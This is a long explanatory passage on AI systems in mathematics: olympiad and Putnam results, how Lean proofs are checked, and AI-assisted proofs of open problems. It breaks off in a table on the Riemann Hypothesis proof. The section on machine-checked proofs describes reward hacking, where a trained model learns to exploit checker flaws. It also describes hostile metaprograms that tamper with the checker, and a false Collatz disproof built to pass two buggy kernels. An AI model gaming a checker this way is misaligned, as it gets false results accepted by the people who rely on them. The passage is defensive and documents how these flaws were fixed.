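| Computing per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
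| 500 chip-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, did not quite double the share of olympiad problems solved. Training also mattered a great deal. The fully trained network solved about 30 per cent of the problems with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

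The results also varied by subject. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics. The translator had also done worst in combinatorics, where it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to learn from, although the subject may be harder to handle in Lean for other reasons.

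### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to state that their first attempts failed, and translating it took them more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

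Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. A Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to disprove the candidates, spending up to ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to problem 6.

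After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. These three included problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems.

Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed to state olympiad geometry, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. It combines a symbolic engine, which derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules, with a language model that suggests points or lines to add to the diagram. Here, the model suggested a point E that formed a right angle with two of the triangle's corners. This point created several pairs of similar triangles, which let the engine finish the proof. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds once it had the problem in its formal language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves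 silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for the original AlphaGeometry.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. Myers chaired the committee that had selected the problems. They gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, at the top of the silver range. Gold started at 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

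The comparison with contestants is unfair to both sides. AlphaProof had days to work rather than hours, and experts prepared its problems. But the combined system earned either seven points or none on each problem, while contestants can earn points for incomplete solutions. In 2026, when the gold cutoff was also 29 points, Kevin Wai of the British team reached it with four full solutions and one point on a fifth problem, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

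### The 2025 olympiad

A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI read the original problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, with no translation needed, as heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics* points out. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also kept to the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session. Both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, according to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. This gave each 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The models were not yet level with the best pupils. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold and five had full marks, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

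Of the two companies, only Google had officially entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Reuters reported, on GDN Online, that IMO judges certified the results of Google and other companies that cooperated with the contest, and asked them to wait until 28 July to publish. OpenAI tested its model independently and had three former IMO medallists grade the proofs, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI published its result on 19 July and said an IMO board member had given it permission to publish after the closing ceremony. The IMO then let the other companies publish early.

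Some people involved in the contest doubted that any AI result deserved to be called official. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), written by someone who graded contestants' work that year, argues that consulting a few individual graders is very different from going through the contest's own channels. However, VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". This is good evidence that qualified graders accepted Google's proofs, but it doesn't show whether they followed the same procedure as for the contestants.

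The procedure matters because grading a prose proof takes judgement. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to mark. If a proof is messy or unusual, graders have to work out whether it is valid, and if it has a gap, they have to agree on how many points to deduct.

Systems that worked in Lean also improved in 2025. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reported that its system Seed-Prover scored 30 points, a silver-level result, and completed a fifth problem after the deadline. The American start-up Harmonic announced Lean proofs of five problems. These systems were close behind those that wrote proofs in prose, but they still needed the problems stated in Lean and, in some cases, extra time.

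### The 2026 olympiad

Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed full marks at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai for their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0 respectively. The British team's results give some idea of how hard this was. Alex Chui was one of the seven contestants with full marks, but his five teammates each scored at most one point on each of problems 3 and 6.

AI companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned all human intervention and that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that the ban extended to choosing among several solutions the model had produced. It also notes that neither company had published enough to compare the models' size, computing power or number of attempts.

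The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul reported in *Premieră mondială* (2026) that both systems went through official grading. The IMO's closing notice, *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), does not mention AI entries, so the public evidence for official grading comes mainly from the companies.

Other systems may be equally strong. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that each scored 42 points. This is much weaker evidence, because Das ran the test after the contest and agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, including those from Anthropic's own entry.

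Several systems score at or near the maximum on the olympiad, so its scores can no longer identify the best one. In mid-2026, harder tests could still do so. The top model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen research-level problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

### PutnamBench and the Putnam competition

PutnamBench is a public collection of Putnam problems with formal statements, which lets developers compare Lean systems without human graders. Scores on it have risen unusually fast. Hubert and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading public system from early 2025, had solved 5.3 per cent of the 189 test problems in the table above, while AlphaProof solved 56.1 per cent. In December 2025 ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5, a new version of its system, scored 88 per cent on PutnamBench.

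Scores on such collections depend on accurate formal statements. DeepMind's researchers found several mistranslated problems in PutnamBench, which its maintainers then corrected. In miniF2F, an older collection of school-level problems, they found some false statements and others with contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable, so a system can solve such a problem without doing the intended mathematics.

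Contestants in the most recent Putnam competition, held in December 2025, had six hours to solve 12 problems. ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of them within nine hours. Axiom Math, an American start-up, reported Lean proofs of all 12, although some took longer than the six hours allowed. Neither system was an official entrant, but anyone can run the checker on a published Lean proof. People need only read the formal statement to confirm that it matches the original problem.

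### Did the systems need a machine checker?

Prose systems beat AlphaProof's 2024 score within a year, so a system does not need to write in Lean to get a high olympiad score. But they used newer language models, which makes the comparison uneven. DeepMind also tried a prose system on the 2024 problems and said that the results "showed great promise", but gave no score. We therefore can't tell how much of an advantage Lean gave AlphaProof at the time.

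The prose models may also have relied on automatic checkers during training. Hubert and colleagues describe two common methods for training on mathematics in prose. One compares a model's final answer with a known answer, and the other uses a system that is not fully reliable to compare the model's reasoning with a reference proof. For a problem with a numerical answer, the first method provides a clear win condition without checking the reasoning. OpenAI said its 2025 model used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, but this does not establish which checkers helped train it or how much they contributed.

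Lean was essential to AlphaProof. Human graders could not have marked attempts at 80 million statements, and a less reliable checker might have rewarded false proofs. Lean also let the system reject most of the wrong answers to two of the 2024 problems.

This precision also limited AlphaProof to problems that people or programs could express in Lean, which ruled out olympiad geometry and made some combinatorics problems difficult even to state. Systems that write proofs in prose avoid this restriction, but someone has to read their proofs. That is manageable for six olympiad problems with known solutions, but much harder for a long proof of something nobody has proved before. DeepMind has continued to use Lean for such unproved problems in a later system, AlphaProof Nexus.

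## What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and how the checker has failed

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were only 99 per cent certain of the proof. Hales then organised a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

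AI systems can now do this kind of work in days, and they also produce new proofs that are too long for any referee to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, set out four questions in November 2026 for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without an error?
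3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### Getting the statement right

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement, on Xena, is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. The code for it still compiles, because it only defines a statement and doesn't claim to prove it. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all zero would not repair it, since 0³ + 5³ = 5³. A correct version requires each of them to be different from zero:

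```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Someone would soon notice the original mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement without a bug in Lean. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can redefine basic operations, so a statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else. Suppose someone redefines "+" so that it always gives 0. The left side of the corrected version is then 0 and the right side is not, so the proof takes only a line or two.

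People can avoid the problem for some famous theorems by using the statement in Mathlib, which its maintainers have checked, but Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state others. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to Xena.

The classification of finite simple groups is another example. A finite group is a finite collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Simple groups are the building blocks of all the others. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Scientific American puts the human proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

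In 2026 Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of a theorem that takes a few lines to state, but the file containing the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of other code. To confirm the statement, someone would have to read about 5,600 of those lines, which contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. The code belongs to TauCeti, a library that, by its own description, AI systems write and review while people set the goals. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

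He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument works only for some mistakes, because if a definition were so loose that it covered many groups besides the intended one, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove.

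### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer found a serious gap two months later, and Wiles needed about a year to fix it. In 2024 Buzzard began a project to write a version of the proof in Lean, and people expected the project to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so only the checking was new. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, but at first they lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating well. About 7 per cent of the code, excluding boilerplate, was left over from those failed efforts. The copies succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so each copy could see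 what to prove next. The finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

Other people can check the proof by compiling the code, but the claim that Claude worked largely without help rests on Anthropic's account. Compiling the code is hard in practice, and Buzzard managed it only on a large machine that Anthropic lent him. When he first tried it on his own computer, he put the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles and could have deleted his files. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

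### Checking what the code has proved

A Lean project can compile without proving the theorem it is said to prove. The code may define the statement but never prove it, or Lean may not compile the file that contains the proof. One of the OpenAI papers released in October claims a full proof of a conjecture from 1960, but according to Xena, the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

A proof may also have gaps. Lean's `sorry` command lets an author skip a proof and come back to it later. The editor shows blue ticks next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on an earlier theorem that uses `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. A complete proof should use only Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean's developers consider harmless. Skipped proofs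 and any assumptions the author has added show up as extra axioms.

These checks are enough for honest mistakes. But a Lean file can contain metaprograms, most commonly tactics, which run during compilation and build parts of proofs or definitions. A hostile metaprogram could tamper with the system that is supposed to check it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, and puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This precaution is sensible even if no one intends to cheat, because reinforcement learning rewards any proof that the checker accepts. A model may therefore learn to exploit a flaw, as the model in Gupta and Joshi's survey learned to write "python".

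For proofs that might be malicious, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. A person writes the formal statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement.
4. It runs the kernel on the exported proof, and can also run an independent checker.

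Anthropic used comparator to confirm that Claude had proved Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that the blue ticks can appear beside an invalid proof. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company found a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a piece of text. It used the bug to produce a very short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue ticks beside it. The bug was outside the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

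### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because people trust it to catch mistakes made everywhere else. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found such a bug in Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. That record may partly reflect how few people were looking. On 22 July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug in Lean 4 that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile metaprogram could use it to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and that the bug did not affect comparator.

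More troublingly, three days later Ramana Kumar published code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, Rust.

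In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda checked that part but omitted an unrelated check. The false proof was built to pass both checkers, because the part that the kernel skipped contained an error that the old version of nanoda missed.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. In logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released new versions of Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

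Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug about a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

A proof written in the usual way could not have triggered the kernel bug, because another part of Lean would have rejected the faulty definition first. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel could avoid that check. Some people proposed restricting metaprograms, but de Moura calls the idea misguided because an attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or its memory directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on other parts of the system.

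He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that people must keep both programs up to date. An honest error is very unlikely to run into two unrelated bugs at once, but someone who knows of a bug in each checker can deliberately build a false proof that exploits both.

### The search for more bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers look for further bugs, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. It found several more programming mistakes in the kernel, and the team had fixed them all by 1 August. Each could be reached only through metaprograms, and nanoda caught every one. A second postmortem, on the wider bug hunt, followed on 24 August.

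According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, a few of these bugs survived the export step, so even careful users who relied on comparator could have accepted a false proof unless they also ran an independent checker.

AI models helped to find nearly all the flaws described here. As models improve, a bug that would once have gone unnoticed for years is more likely to turn up in a training run or an attack, but developers can use the same models to find it first.

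### Several kernels instead of one

Nanoda was already one of several alternatives to the official kernel, which is written in C++. Lean (2026) named three in June and invited people to submit more to a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that community members have since checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with kernels they built themselves.

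Extra kernels help only to the extent that they fail in different ways. The lean4lean kernel follows the official one closely, and its documentation, *Lean-for-Lean*, had warned that it "likely shares some implementation bugs with" the official kernel, as it did with the Collatz bug. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, is trying to prove that it works correctly, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

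### Kernels with their own proofs of soundness

A mathematical proof that a kernel never accepts a contradiction would be stronger evidence than agreement between kernels. Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean 3 was consistent, but his proof did not cover the program that implements it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that Lean 4 then added features that the proof did not cover either.

De Moura announced a kernel called con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026). Claude wrote the program and the proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted in set theory so that every theorem is true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. It is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds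 on eight processor threads.

The proof depends on several assumptions, including that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Carneiro's 2019 result, whose approach con-leche follows, needed the usual axioms of mathematics plus the existence of extremely large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. Few mathematicians expect these to lead to a contradiction, but nobody can rule one out from the usual axioms alone. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as powerful as Lean can't prove its own consistency.

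The proof about con-leche is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. If that kernel still has a bug, it could have accepted a faulty proof. But the proof would have to use the bug, and triggering the known kernel bugs required specially built code. Checking the same proof with the other kernels would reduce the risk further.

Finally, the proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the running program also depends on Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks such as managing memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, found by running a verified file-compression program on many test inputs.

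To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same compiler or runtime fault is very unlikely to affect both. The proof relies on a tool called Aeneas to represent the Rust program correctly in Lean, so users have to trust Aeneas too.

Lean now comes with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all of them along with the official kernel. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of possibly giving a wrong answer. None of these programs can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so a loose definition of a sporadic group would pass all of them.

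The size of recent proofs also makes them harder to check. Axiom Math has turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Xataka reports that Nanoda checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann Hypothesis proof in 28 minutes, using 80 threads. But one recent proof has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of running independent kernels does not scale to projects this large. His team is working on a more compact export format and ways to recheck only the parts of a project that have changed.

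## Open mathematical problems: proofs found with AI

The setter of a contest problem already knows a solution, but an open problem has no known solution, so people have to read a claimed proof or check it with a program such as Lean. AI systems settled a well-known geometry problem in May 2026 and helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis that November. As the proofs became longer and harder to read, mathematicians argued about which theorems AI had proved and whether anyone had learned much from the proofs.

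### Two counterexamples

The geometry problem came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. With a spacing of a fifth of a unit, each such point has 12 neighbours one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs. Four of them are five steps away in a straight line, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids give even more pairs per point as n increases, but the gain is very slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

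In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that the argument contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians have since built on it. Mathematicians could judge the argument by reading it. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus instead looks for Lean proofs, and has targeted other Erdős problems and conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

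In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's best model had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The conjecture is about sets of polynomials that map each point of a space to a point in the same space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. Under the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the map. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. Few open problems have answers this easy to check, since a person or computer only has to calculate the determinant and substitute the two points into the polynomials.

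### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u can sharpen differences in speed, while viscosity smooths them out. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning its velocity grows without limit in a finite time. The much simpler equation dy/dt = y² shows how this can happen. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

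The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 31 August Alpöge posted a cryptic message that people at OpenAI took to mean that Anthropic had solved one of them. The next day, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI began using a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing on a number of problems. About a week later it announced a flow that blows up. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI had set thousands of agents (copies of a model that do long tasks on their own) to work on the question. The Lean version runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, according to Superinteressante. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the result is correct.

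Mathematicians disagreed about whether it answered the prize question, because the flow needs an outside force designed to make it blow up. This gives the prover more freedom, since one can choose a flow first and then calculate the required force from the equation. The hard part is finding a flow that becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Under Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, a proof of any of four results qualifies. Two are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no force, and the other two are that solutions can break down, with a smooth force allowed. A blow-up with a suitable force can therefore meet the written condition. But according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, the central question for many mathematicians is whether a fluid can blow up without a force.

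There was also a dispute over credit. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted proofs that several related fluid equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had used language models from Anthropic and OpenAI to extend a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The researcher called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to the Hindustan Times.

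On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. If correct, it would settle the version of the problem that OpenAI's critics care about. The next day, however, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the argument depended on an unreleased numerical calculation, so other people could not yet check the whole proof.

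### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Counts of the results in them range from 377 to 706, depending on what counts as a separate result. About 290 theorems came with Lean code (see the first section), but for some 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Roughly 400 papers had no Lean code, so the three retractions within five weeks give only a minimum for the number of errors.

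Avigad and colleagues found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but also many cases where the written proof and the Lean code differed. They called most of the written proofs impenetrable.

The most important result was about the Riemann zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The points where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimate is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁰, that is about 10¹⁵ if θ is 0.75 and 10¹⁰ if θ is 0.5. The Riemann Hypothesis says that θ is 0.5, the lowest possible value. Before October nobody had proved that any value below 1 works. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis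 says only that one does, and OpenAI's model proved it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through this proof within two weeks and found that it connected known concepts in unexpected ways but introduced no new ones. The proof relied partly on techniques developed by Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Radziwiłł told Quanta that most consequences of the Riemann Hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

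A release of successful proofs doesn't show how often the model failed. To measure the failure rate, researchers need a set of problems chosen in advance. On one such set, First Proof, the best model scored 6 out of 10. Those problems were not famous open questions, so the success rate on famous ones may be much lower.

### Yang–Mills and the missing mass gap

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It said the work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which it called part of another Millennium Prize problem. Solving the full problem requires proving that such a theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning that every particle in it has at least some fixed minimum mass above zero.

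One way to construct such a theory is to define it on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of these grid theories approaches a limit, but not what the limit is like. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that approaches some number, but that number might be 0. The limit of the grid theories could be a trivial theory in which particles never interact.

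A group of physicists reviewed the proof, affirmed the result and released the Lean code with their own assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that the theorem is not the one in the prize problem. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, says that a compactness proof of existence does not count unless it also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof uses compactness without establishing the required properties. OpenAI claimed to have solved only part of the problem, but if Woit is right, it has not solved that part either. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept that the code proves the theorem it states.

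### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Claude had already tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in August. It failed but made significant progress on a related problem, according to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Understanding AI reports that skilled forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

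Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had studied number theory with it in mind. By his account, the work that led to the proof began on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. One of the release's less noticed results reminded him of a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge thought of combining Stepanov's argument with a second idea and identified the situation where the two might work together. Claude then developed the technical argument, including parts that Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand. They finished late on 15 November, according to Mint (2026).

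Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to announce the proof. The company was about to hold its first public share sale, and Alpöge waited until the day after it. He called the timing horrible and denied any cynical reason for it.

Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so accounts of how he and Claude divided the work rely on his own description. The Hindustan Times concludes that Claude did not work alone. In a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge also used a version of Claude that was not available to the public, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

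### The argument

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial's first four derivatives are also zero at each solution, then each solution counts as five zeros (it has multiplicity five), and the limit drops to 20.

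Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over to them directly. A possible substitute is divisibility. Zero is the only whole number divisible by 2²⁰ and smaller than 2²⁰ in size, so mathematicians can reach strong conclusions about a quantity by showing that it is both highly divisible and small. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this conflict between divisibility and size as one of the proof's central ideas.

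To get the effect of multiplicity, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain acts as one extra count. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians most.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps:

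1. The chains of lifts show that a certain combination of sums over primes stays below x^(1/2+9ε) throughout some very long ranges of x, where ε can be as small as one likes.
2. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above ½ would make this combination too large somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros that matter come in pairs, mirrored about the line of numbers with real part ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left either, and all of them lie on it.

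For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would produce swings of about x^0.6. If ε is 0.005, the upper limit is x^0.545. When x is 10^100, the swings reach about 10^60, far above the limit of 10^54.5. Mathematicians have long understood the second and third steps well, so the difficulty is in the first.

### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He did not publish a proof in ordinary language.

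*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes the negative even numbers because the function is known to be zero there and the hypothesis concerns only its other zeros. It excludes 1 because the function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

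The Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four questions within a day.

| Question | What people found |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that it does |
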